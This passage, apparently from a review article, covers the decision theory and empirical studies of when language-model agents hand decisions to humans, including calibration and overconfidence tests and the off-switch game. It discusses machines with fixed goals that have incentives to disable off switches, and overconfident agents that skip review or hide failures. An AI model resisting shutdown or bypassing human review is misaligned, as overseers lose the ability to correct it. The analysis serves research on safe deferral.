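A bias of five points adds only 0.01 to the average loss, but a bias of 15 points adds nine times as much. The extra loss grows with the square of the bias because a larger bias makes the agent act alone on more cases, and the added cases are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

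*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small language model that can pass hard problems to a larger one. It proves that if the agent uses the right threshold, the extra loss is at most w times the average error in its estimates, where w is the loss from a mistake. For an average error of 15 percentage points and a w of 4, the limit is 0.60. The extra loss in the example is far lower, at 0.09, because most cases stay on the correct side of the threshold.

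Real biases can be much larger than 15 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but completed 22% of their tasks.

### When a mistake costs fifty times as much as a question

If the penalty for a mistake rises to 50 and everything else stays the same, the confidence threshold for acting alone rises to 0.98. Even a perfectly calibrated agent then acts alone on only 4% of cases.

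| Error in the agent's estimate | Mistake costs 4: asks below | Average cost | Mistake costs 50: asks below | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points underconfident | always asks | 1.00 | always asks | 1.00 |
| 15 points underconfident | 0.90 | 0.84 | always asks | 1.00 |
| 5 points underconfident | 0.80 | 0.76 | always asks | 1.00 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 points overconfident | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.105 |
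| 15 points overconfident | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 2.105 |
| 25 points overconfident | never asks | 1.00 | 0.73 | 4.105 |

When the loss from a mistake is 4, overconfidence and underconfidence do equal harm. When it is 50, underconfidence adds at most 0.02 to the agent's loss, because at worst the agent asks every time. Five points of overconfidence add 0.125, and an agent that never asked would have a loss of 12.5.

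The difference comes from how large a loss a single bad choice can cause. A needless question adds a loss of at most 1. Acting alone when the agent should have asked can add 49 more than asking. High stakes also leave little to gain from acting alone, so a small bias is enough to cancel the gain. In this example, two points of overconfidence bring the loss to 1.00, the same as always asking. With cases spread evenly around the threshold, the break-even bias is always c/w, which was 25 points when the loss from a mistake was 4.

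A designer who knows that an agent's estimates are off by a few points, but not in which direction, should err toward a confidence threshold that is too high when mistakes would be serious. This advice assumes that the human's answers don't get worse as questions accumulate. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that they do, since testers caught fewer of these commands as a session went on.

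### Overrating its own decision while the user is away

The same mistake can be put into the Electric Elves model, where the drawback of asking is mainly the wait. Suppose the team loses a steady 1 for each minute without a decision. The user takes five minutes on average to answer and is equally likely to answer at any moment. The user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. Asking and waiting as long as necessary gives 10 − 5 = 5 on average, which beats the 4 from deciding at once. With a steady loss per minute, a time limit wouldn't help.

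If the agent rates its own decision at 6, it compares 6 with the 5 it expects from asking, decides immediately and gets 4. The overestimate does harm only if it exceeds 5. An agent that rated its decision at 4.9 would also be overconfident, but it would still ask and would lose nothing.

Overrating does much less harm when the wait cost accelerates. In the earlier workstation example, if Friday rated its own decision at 6 instead of 4, it would still ask, but it would take the decision back after 7.3 minutes instead of 8.6. The expected result would fall only from 7.40 to 7.34. Friday would stop asking only if it rated its decision above 9.5. Here the bias mostly changes how long the agent waits, so a strategy with a time limit can tolerate considerable overconfidence.

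### Misjudging the human

An agent can hand over at the wrong point even when it rates its own decision correctly. In the earlier example where waiting loses value at a steady rate, an agent might correctly rate its decision at 4 but wrongly think the user takes seven minutes to answer. It then values waiting at 3, so it decides at once and gets 4 instead of the 5 it would have got by waiting, as the overconfident agent did.

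The opposite mistake can be far worse. Suppose the agent believes its user is at the workstation, but the user has left with the Palm and will take an hour to answer on average, the figure Scerri and colleagues used. The agent expects 5 from waiting, but if it waits until the answer comes, it gets 10 − 60 = −50 on average. An agent could guard against this by treating silence as evidence that the user has left, since a user at the workstation would have less than a 2% chance of not answering within 20 minutes.

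Expert availability also depends on how many questions are already waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a language model that shares a small pool of experts among many queries. The model asks an expert when its confidence is below 1 − M/w, where w is the penalty for an error and M is the total penalty for asking one more question, including the delay it causes for later ones. In their experiments, the penalty for a review alone was a quarter of the penalty for an error, which would give a threshold of 0.75 if the queue were ignored. With the queue included, the best threshold never exceeds 0.69, even when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue grows. A system that kept its threshold at 0.75 would ask too often, especially when the experts were busiest.

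The basic rule assumes that asking always produces the right answer. In Shaikh's version, the helper is right only with probability q, so the expected cost of asking is c + (1 − q)w, and the threshold becomes q − c/w. Suppose again that the request itself costs 1 and a mistake costs 4. If the human is right 90% of the time, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 0.65. An agent that assumes the human is always right will ask below 0.75, as would an agent that knew the human's accuracy but underestimated its own by ten points. An observer who saw only the agent's requests could not tell which of the two mistakes it was making.

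The case for asking too much when the stakes are high is also weaker if the human is fallible. Suppose that a mistake carries a loss of 50 and the human is right 80% of the time. The best threshold for asking is 0.78, which gives an average loss of 8.58. An agent that thinks the human is infallible asks whenever its confidence is below 0.98, and its average loss is 10.58. The extra 2.00 is more than the 1.125 that 15 points of overconfidence added when the human was always right.

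The relevant q is the helper's accuracy on the cases it receives. Shaikh tested a small coding model and a larger one on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 80.9% of them, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the smaller one failed. An agent that set q to 80.9% would overestimate the benefit of asking for help. The helper here was another model, but human helpers presumably also do worse on the harder cases.

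An expert's skill also varies over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Specificity is only one part of accuracy, but an 11-point drop is large compared with the examples above. The paper includes no penalty for consulting the expert, so its best rule is to hand over a case whenever the expert's current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's.

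Their system estimates that chance from the expert's recent results. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it consistently outperformed a system that ignored time. Their system gets feedback on whether the expert was right only for the cases it hands over, and otherwise keeps using the last result. A system that stops consulting a tired radiologist may therefore be slow to detect that the radiologist has recovered.

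### What a new threshold can repair

A steady bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it. The agent in the first example was 25 points overconfident and never asked when its threshold was 0.75. With a threshold of 1.00, it would ask about exactly the right cases, and the average cost would drop from 1.00 back to 0.75. Bachar and colleagues' search for the lowest-cost threshold corrects the bias without measuring it, because it finds the threshold that suits the uncorrected scores.

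An agent that gave every case a confidence of 0.75 would also cost 1.00. But like Assistant A, the calendar assistant with no discrimination, it would gain nothing from a new threshold.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain that recalibration that only stretches or shifts the confidence scale keeps the cases in the same order. If an agent may act alone on, for example, the 60% of cases where it is most confident, it will act on the same cases before and after recalibration and make the same mistakes. In their tests on image classifiers, a standard recalibration method greatly reduced the calibration error but left the gap to a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that gap the most because it changed the order.

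The confidence errors of agents built on language models often seem to be at least partly repairable. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate under all three methods it tested, but was still useful for ranking cases. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already committed to instead of criticising it.

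Discrimination is useful only if it separates cases near the threshold. Suppose an agent can tell only whether its chance of being right is above or below 0.75. If a mistake is 4 times as bad as asking, the agent does as well as one with perfect estimates. If a mistake is 50 times as bad, it has to ask every time, because it is wrong in one in eight of the cases where it puts its chance above 0.75. A team that tested the agent only on tasks where mistakes are minor would not discover this problem before giving it tasks where they are serious.

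High stakes can also make a simple bias impossible to correct, because confidence can't go above 100%. The agent that is five points overconfident reports 100% for every case where its true chance of being right is above 95%. When the penalty for a mistake is 50, it should ask about the cases between 95% and 98% and act on those above 98%, but it reports 100% for all of them. Given only these reports, the best policy is to have it ask about everything.

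Saketos and colleagues had two small language models answer each question in a medical multiple-choice set 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. When all 20 answers matched, for a score of 100%, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Below that level, accuracy barely varied with the score. They measured each system's extra loss compared with a system that knew the true accuracy at every score from the start. This extra loss was 20 to 65 times as large for a system that treated the scores as calibrated as for the best system that learned from the experts' corrections.

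A single correction also fails when the bias differs between kinds of task. An agent that is 15 points overconfident about half its tasks and 15 points underconfident about the other half has no bias on average, yet in the first example its loss would be 0.84 on both halves. GPT-5-mini's errors partly cancelled out in this way in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests. A separate threshold for each kind of task would fix this, but someone must know the kinds in advance and have enough results for each.

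No threshold can catch mistakes that look exactly like successes. Shaikh simulated a small model that was right 60% of the time and could hand over to a stronger one that was right 90% of the time. Some of the small model's failures were then made to produce the same signals as its successes. When 30% of the failures were disguised, the whole system's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of problems handed over fell from 47% to 37%. Anyone watching only the number of handovers would have thought the small model was improving.

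Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better rule for handing over. In the proof, though, "calibration" means closeness to the best probability the available signals allow, which also includes discrimination. Shaikh notes that a large calibration error proves there is a problem, but a small one doesn't rule one out.

Even a repairable bias takes evidence to correct, and the agent's choices limit that evidence. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the question to an expert. If answers at one confidence level happen to do well in the first few reviews, a system that trusts the running average will start accepting every answer at that level, and it will get no further reviews to correct its estimate. Their method uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate until enough reviews have come in, so at first it asks the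 expert more often than it needs to.

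## How well language models know when to ask

Tests published since December 2025 suggest that language models act on their confidence when deciding whether to ask for help, and that this confidence is often wrong.

### Eight models and four kinds of decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict decisions that people had already made: whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The researchers could therefore score every prediction against the recorded decision.

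Each test was a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model read the case and made a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose between implementing it and escalating to a human. In the main version, the first turn also contained a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The hint gave the language model a rough estimate of how accurate its prediction would be, so the researchers could see how the escalation rate changed with accuracy.

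They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold | Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano | 91% | GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | Mistral Small 24B | 85% |

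A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above half even when a prediction is certain to be right. Model size doesn't predict how readily a model escalates. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The prompts didn't specify how bad a mistake is compared with a question, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. By the threshold formula, GPT-5-mini behaves as if a mistake were about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad. A company that swapped one model for the other would change how often its staff get interrupted, even if it changed no settings.

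The same curves gave the accuracy that each model assumed when it had no hint. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint and also 30% when the hint implied 85% accuracy, its assumed accuracy was 85%. Across 304 pairings of a model with a group of similar cases, the model was overconfident in 201 (66%). Qwen3.5-9B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 4 Maverick were overconfident in 75% to 92% of their groups, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most of theirs.

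This method never asks a model how confident it is, so it doesn't depend on honest or articulate self-reports. It assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's view of its own accuracy. If a model escalated because a prompt without statistics looked incomplete, the method would count it as underconfident. Several escalation curves went up and down instead of falling steadily, so a single threshold per model is a rough summary.

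GPT-5-mini appears well calibrated on average, with an assumed accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its assumed accuracy was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. Suppose it should ask whenever its accuracy is below 75%. If it is right about 90% of a group of loan applications but underestimates its accuracy by 38 points, it assumes 52% and asks about all of them. If it is right about 60% of a group of comments but overestimates its accuracy by 27 points, it assumes 87% and handles them all alone. Both choices are wrong, but a test that reported only the overall average would show almost no miscalibration.

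The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and measured how often each made the choice that follows from this ratio. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without the instruction and 63.9% with it. Extended reasoning alone didn't help (61.9%), but combining it with the instruction raised the score to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the instruction alone, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned more. The prompts in these tests still contained the hint, so the scores measure how well a model applies a probability supplied to it.

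### Confidence as a control on behaviour

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B, the last being the model whose confidence drove its decisions to abstain. The models first answered 1,000 factual questions, and had to pick one of four options for each. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled using separate questions to match the success rate. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten levels of confidence. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

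GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted when it would abstain about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. At 77% confidence, it was about equally likely to answer or abstain.

But GPT-4o didn't choose very well when to abstain. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. The rescaled confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, high enough that a model answering only its most confident 43% of questions should get at least 80% of them right. So GPT-4o's probabilities contained a lot of information that it didn't use when deciding whether to abstain.

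To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it answered questions. They first computed the average difference in activity between 25 questions where its confidence in the best answer was far above its confidence in abstaining and 25 where the two were close. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference could not simply reflect whether its answers were right. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of them when pushed hard toward low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed hard toward high confidence.

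Since the contrast included Gemma's inclination to abstain, some effect on how often it answered was almost guaranteed, though the size of the effect is impressive. As Gemma went from answering a third of the questions to answering 93% of them, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Accuracy would have fallen much further if Gemma had been good at telling which questions it could answer correctly.

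The models didn't follow explicit thresholds as written. GPT-4o abstained half the time when it was 80% confident, even with a stated threshold of only 46%. Under the original wording, Gemma almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the most effective one.

Models' stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than their rescaled probabilities were. But in all four models, it helped predict abstention even after accounting for those probabilities. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4. A model's decision to abstain therefore seems to depend partly on a self-assessment that is less accurate than another signal it already has.

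Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how models respond when someone else supplies their self-assessment. After a model had reasoned through a question, they added one sentence to the end of its reasoning: "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could continue reasoning, and then either answered or called a tool for help. They tested nine open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GLM-Z1 families, with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters, on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions.

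In every case, the sentence of doubt led to more tool calls than the sentence of confidence. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points. For two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

The researchers also checked whether the changed decisions were the right ones to change. They had the models answer every question without a tool, and counted a change as well targeted if the model ended up asking for help with a question it got wrong alone, or answering one it got right. Only 42% of changes were well targeted in the median test, about 2 points better than changing decisions at random. (Random changes do worse than a coin flip here because most of the changes were toward the tool, and the models could answer most of the questions without it.)

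This test is harsh in that the inserted sentence was unrelated to the question, so a model that trusted it completely would score no better than chance. The models may still have some sense of their competence. In 17 of 18 tests without an inserted sentence, they called the tool more often for questions they got wrong on their own, though the median difference was only 5.6 points. But they mostly failed to notice when the inserted sentence was wrong.

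### When confidence points the wrong way

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that a model's stated confidence can be worse than uninformative. They tested four small models (OLMo-3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B) on questions that included ordinary facts, true facts that sound unlikely, and things that don't exist, such as an invented syndrome or a conference talk that nobody gave. They then asked the models, "How confident are you in this answer?"

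The models reported moderate confidence in facts they got right and the highest confidence in plausible fabrications. The AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, so they usually reported higher confidence in a wrong answer than in a right one. An agent that escalated only its low-confidence answers would tend to send the human correct answers and let fabrications through without review.

A signal that is reliably backwards is still useful, because reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. But that only works if the signal is backwards for every kind of question, and it wasn't, since the models reported more uncertainty about things nobody could know, such as future events. Mason and Anand also describe the self-report test only briefly, without giving a rating scale or results for each model, so their figure is weaker evidence than the other measurements here.

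Entropy, which doesn't rely on the model's report, worked better. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability across the possible next words, and it is low when one word dominates. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, average entropy distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length. It failed on academic citations, where the models produced fake references with lower entropy than real ones.

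This can be consistent with the DeepMind result, in which confidence guided behaviour sensibly enough, because a signal can control what a model does without being accurate. In the DeepMind and *Nudgeability* experiments, changing a model's confidence changed its behaviour a lot but barely improved its choice of cases. Mason and Anand tested only whether the reports matched the truth, not behaviour.

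The type of question probably explains part of the remaining difference. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, and an unsure model can divide its probability among the options. A question about an invented syndrome has no right answer that could draw probability away from a fluent made-up one. How confidence is measured also matters. The DeepMind researchers got their best results from rescaled probabilities and found stated confidence less accurate. Mason and Anand's inverted figures are for stated confidence alone, and their internal measure pointed the right way for most questions.

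Model size doesn't fit the other results very well as an explanation for the inversion, although Mason and Anand asked only models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for their confidence. The rescaled probabilities of Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of only 0.62, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the larger model of a family could be better or worse calibrated than the smaller one. Mason and Anand found that entropy still worked on models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They report no self-ratings from those larger models, so the inversion may or may not occur in them.

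### Forecasting success on long tasks

An agent working on a long task has more chances to ask than a model answering one question, but knowing when to ask is harder because its success depends on many steps it hasn't taken yet. Gemini 3 Pro agents, for example, predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks that often require changes to several files.

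Kaddour and colleagues ran three models on 100 of these tasks. They then had a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance of success at different stages. The second agent could read the code but not run it. The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
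| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After finishing | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After finishing, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The agents' confidence estimates fell as the work progressed, but by nearly the same amount whether the agent went on to succeed or fail, so the drop was a poor warning sign. If Claude Opus 4.5 had asked for help whenever its estimate fell below 50%, it would have asked on most tasks by the three-quarter mark, including most of those it would later solve. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, as its estimates became somewhat more informative.

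All three models' confidence estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before they started than after they saw the finished work. In one example, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the task involved an obscure setting that it couldn't look up. After reading a plausible-looking solution, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. The researchers suggest that coherent code distracts the agent from the task's difficulty. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, though, the differences in separation, measured by AUROC, could be due to chance.

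Telling the agent to find bugs reduced its overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction did far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding instruction. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on tasks that had failed, which no such correction could achieve, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

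Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked agents to estimate their own chance of success after every tool call. They tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Claude models on 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models and asked different questions. Kaddour and colleagues told the estimating agent to look for signs of confusion in another agent's work.

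The Sonnet models' confidence estimates got better at separating successes from failures during the early steps, but were later worse at it than at the start. The models quickly grew confident on tasks they would solve, but they also slowly grew confident on tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling the two apart as they worked. The models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

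In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half, and accepting every contract or none would therefore earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half within five contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting and earned roughly nothing.

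Sonnet 3.5 gained mainly by becoming more cautious overall, and hardly improved at telling which tasks it could do. Its stated estimates of its chance of success also stayed too high. Across all the models, though, decisions to accept or decline tasks were roughly rational given the models' own estimates. The fault is therefore in the estimates, and an agent of this kind would ask at about the right time if it had the right probability.

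### Newer models and training

The most recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in these tests of long tasks are GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and all three companies have released stronger models since. Stronger models could be better calibrated without being any better at predicting which tasks they will solve. A successor that solved 60% of its tasks and predicted a 61% chance of success on every one would be almost perfectly calibrated but, like Assistant A, would have no discrimination.

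Newer and more capable language models are not always better at predicting whether they will succeed. When Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they would solve. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Training can make an agent's stated confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent does chores through text commands. The agent attempted each task several times and was rewarded when the confidence it stated at each step matched the final outcome. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it solved no fewer tasks.

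The paper also separates knowing that a task is hard from knowing that the current attempt is going badly, which a single score mixes together. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. The first ability is enough for deciding whether to hand over a task at the start, but an agent that should stop halfway needs the second.

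### Handing over in the middle

Shaikh let a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, pass any of 257 short Python problems to the 7-billion-parameter version while still writing its answer. Shaikh estimated the small model's chance of success from the probabilities it gave to each piece of text as it wrote, rather than from any confidence it stated. The estimate came from a simple statistical formula fitted to other attempts whose outcome was known.

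At the beginning of an answer, the uncertainty estimate was about as good as chance at telling failing answers from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.51. By the end, the AUROC had reached 0.76. The improvement came from accumulating evidence over the course of the answer, because the signal at any one moment was erratic. Between about 25% and 55% of the way through, failing answers showed less uncertainty than successful ones, so a system that reacted only to the latest signal would have done badly there.

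When the estimate had to stay above 0.5, the small model handed 37% of the problems to the larger one, on average after writing 29% of its answer. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%, while the two models together generated slightly less text than the small one would have generated alone. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding which problems to hand over took about 40% more text for the same accuracy. The amount of text understates the computation used when problems are handed over, since each word from the larger model takes more computation.

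Both models failed the same 43 problems, so even perfect handovers would have solved only 83.3%. Shaikh tested one pair of models on one set of problems in a single run, and chose the threshold after seeing how different values performed. The problems were also much shorter than real programming work. The helper was another model that answers at once, so the test left out the delays and interruptions that made asking a problem for the Electric Elves agents.

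Still, the estimate became more informative as the work went on, unlike most of the stated estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The tasks and models are too different for a fair comparison, but the contrast fits the DeepMind finding that a model's probabilities can contain information missing from its words.

### How often coding agents ask in practice

Evidence from agents in everyday use consists mostly of records of behaviour, whereas laboratory tests can check every answer. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy analysed interruptions in about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, according to figure captions reposted by MarketNews. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic's summary of the study.

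Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, another summary, reports that the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%). These questions were mostly not about whether the agent was likely to be right. Someone choosing between approaches is often telling the agent what they want, much as Friday's users told it whether they were coming to a meeting. An agent could be very good at recognising when it doesn't know what the user wants and still be badly overconfident about whether its code works.

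Users' interruptions give some evidence of the questions that Claude Code didn't ask. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context, and another 17% came because the agent seemed slow or stuck. If the first share also holds for the most complex tasks, users supplied missing context in about 2% of turns on those tasks. This is a lower limit on how often the agent lacked context, since users have to notice a problem before they interrupt.

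Users still watch the agent to some degree. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%, according to an excerpt that CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, shared with its members. Experienced users also interrupted more often. They seem to have stopped approving each action and instead step in when something looks wrong, which works best when they can see the mistake as the agent makes it.

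## What the off-switch game says about handing over control

An agent may know that it could be wrong and still have no reason to let a human overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would have such a reason. They were worried about machines with fixed goals, which have an incentive to disable their off switches because they can't achieve those goals once they are off.

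In their game, a machine tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The human knows, but can't write it all down. The machine has one possible action in mind and moves first, with three options:

- act at once, giving the human no chance to stop it
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the machine off
- switch itself off

U is what the action is worth to the human, and it can be negative. The human knows U, while the machine has only a probability for each value it might take. The payoffs go to both of them equally:

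| Machine's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

### Why waiting never loses

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, whereas acting always yields U and switching off always yields 0. Waiting does at least as well as either alternative for every value of U, so it also does at least as well on average.

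Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the benefit of waiting as Δ, the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative. With a rational human,

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The expression with U > 0 is the expected benefit the machine would give up by switching itself off. The expression with U < 0 is the expected harm it would do by acting. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of a benefit of 2 and a 10% chance of a harm of 10. Acting is worth 0.8 on average. Waiting is worth 1.8, because the human stops the action when it would be harmful, so Δ is 1.0. Δ is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

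The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U, the value to the human of the machine's proposed action. If lightning, rather than the human, sometimes switched the machine off, waiting would yield U or 0 at random, which on average can't beat choosing the option with the higher expected value. "The Off-Switch Game" compares its proof to the theorem that free information never lowers expected value.

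If a machine is certain about U, waiting makes no difference when the human is rational, but the machine does better by not waiting when the human might err.

### When the human makes mistakes

To allow for errors, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who sometimes gives the wrong answer, mostly when little is at stake. Their second theorem covers a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

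Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

- **σ²** measures how uncertain the machine is about the action's value.
- **E[π′]** measures how well the human's answers track that value. π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how quickly this probability rises as the action gets better, averaged over the machine's beliefs.
- **|μ|** is the size of the action's expected value, whether positive or negative.
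- **Pr(C)** is the probability that the human corrects the machine, meaning that the human overrides what it would have done on its best guess.

The machine would lose |μ|Pr(C) if corrections came at random, and it gains σ²E[π′] because they don't. It has most reason to wait when it is very uncertain and the human judges well. A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool is the opposite case. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so *The Off-Switch Game* argues that it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

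"The Off-Switch Game" also concludes that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In the paper's simulations, a designer could make a machine more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than its evidence justified. But the machine then produced less value because it became worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

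### The same choice as transfer of control

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game describes any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human. In the notation for transfer-of-control strategies, acting is A and waiting is H.

If every bad action does the same harm w, the game also yields the escalation threshold of 1 − c/w. Asking has no penalty in the game, so c is 0, the threshold is 100%, and the machine should ask unless it is certain that its action is good.

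The uncertainty in the game is about what the human wants. A coding agent's confidence estimate is mostly about whether its code works, and its user may know less about that than it does. Friday, the Electric Elves office agent, faced something closer to the game when it had to judge whether its user was willing to give a presentation. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a machine that knew the human's preferences exactly might lack some fact that the human has.)

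The human in the game also answers immediately, so the game leaves out the harm from waiting for a reply, which was the main factor in Friday's decisions. The human can only accept or veto the machine's proposal, whereas Friday's users could tell it to do something else.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose an action has an expected value of 1, and the true standard deviation of its possible values is 2. It then has a 31% chance of being harmful, and asking a rational human is worth about 0.40. A machine that believes the standard deviation is only 0.5 estimates the chance of harm at 2% and the value of asking at about 0.004.

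If asking carries no penalty, the overconfident machine asks even though it estimates a gain of only 0.004. It gets the full 0.40, because the human's answer doesn't depend on the machine's estimate. But if asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the machine doesn't ask and misses the net gain of 0.30 that a well-calibrated machine would get.

The error has to be large to cause this, because the machine would still ask if it put the spread at anything above about 1.07, just over half the true figure. Overrating the action can also make the machine skip the question. If it has the spread right but expects the action to be worth 3 instead of 1, it puts the value of asking at only 0.06 and doesn't ask.

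If the human is fallible, overconfidence can do harm even when asking carries no penalty. Suppose the human misjudges the value of each action by a random amount with a spread of 2. By the second theorem, asking is actually worth 0.17. The machine that believes the action's value has a spread of 0.5 expects to lose 0.27 by asking, so it acts alone.

| Situation | What asking is worth | What the overconfident machine thinks it is worth | Loss from overconfidence |
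|---|---|---|---|
| Free question, rational human | 0.40 | 0.004 | none |
| Question costs 0.1, rational human | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Free question, fallible human | 0.17 | −0.27 | 0.17 |

The proof that waiting is never the worse choice protects people from a badly calibrated machine only if asking takes no time or effort and the human makes no mistakes. Few people who use coding agents can meet either condition.

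### A machine that is certain and wrong

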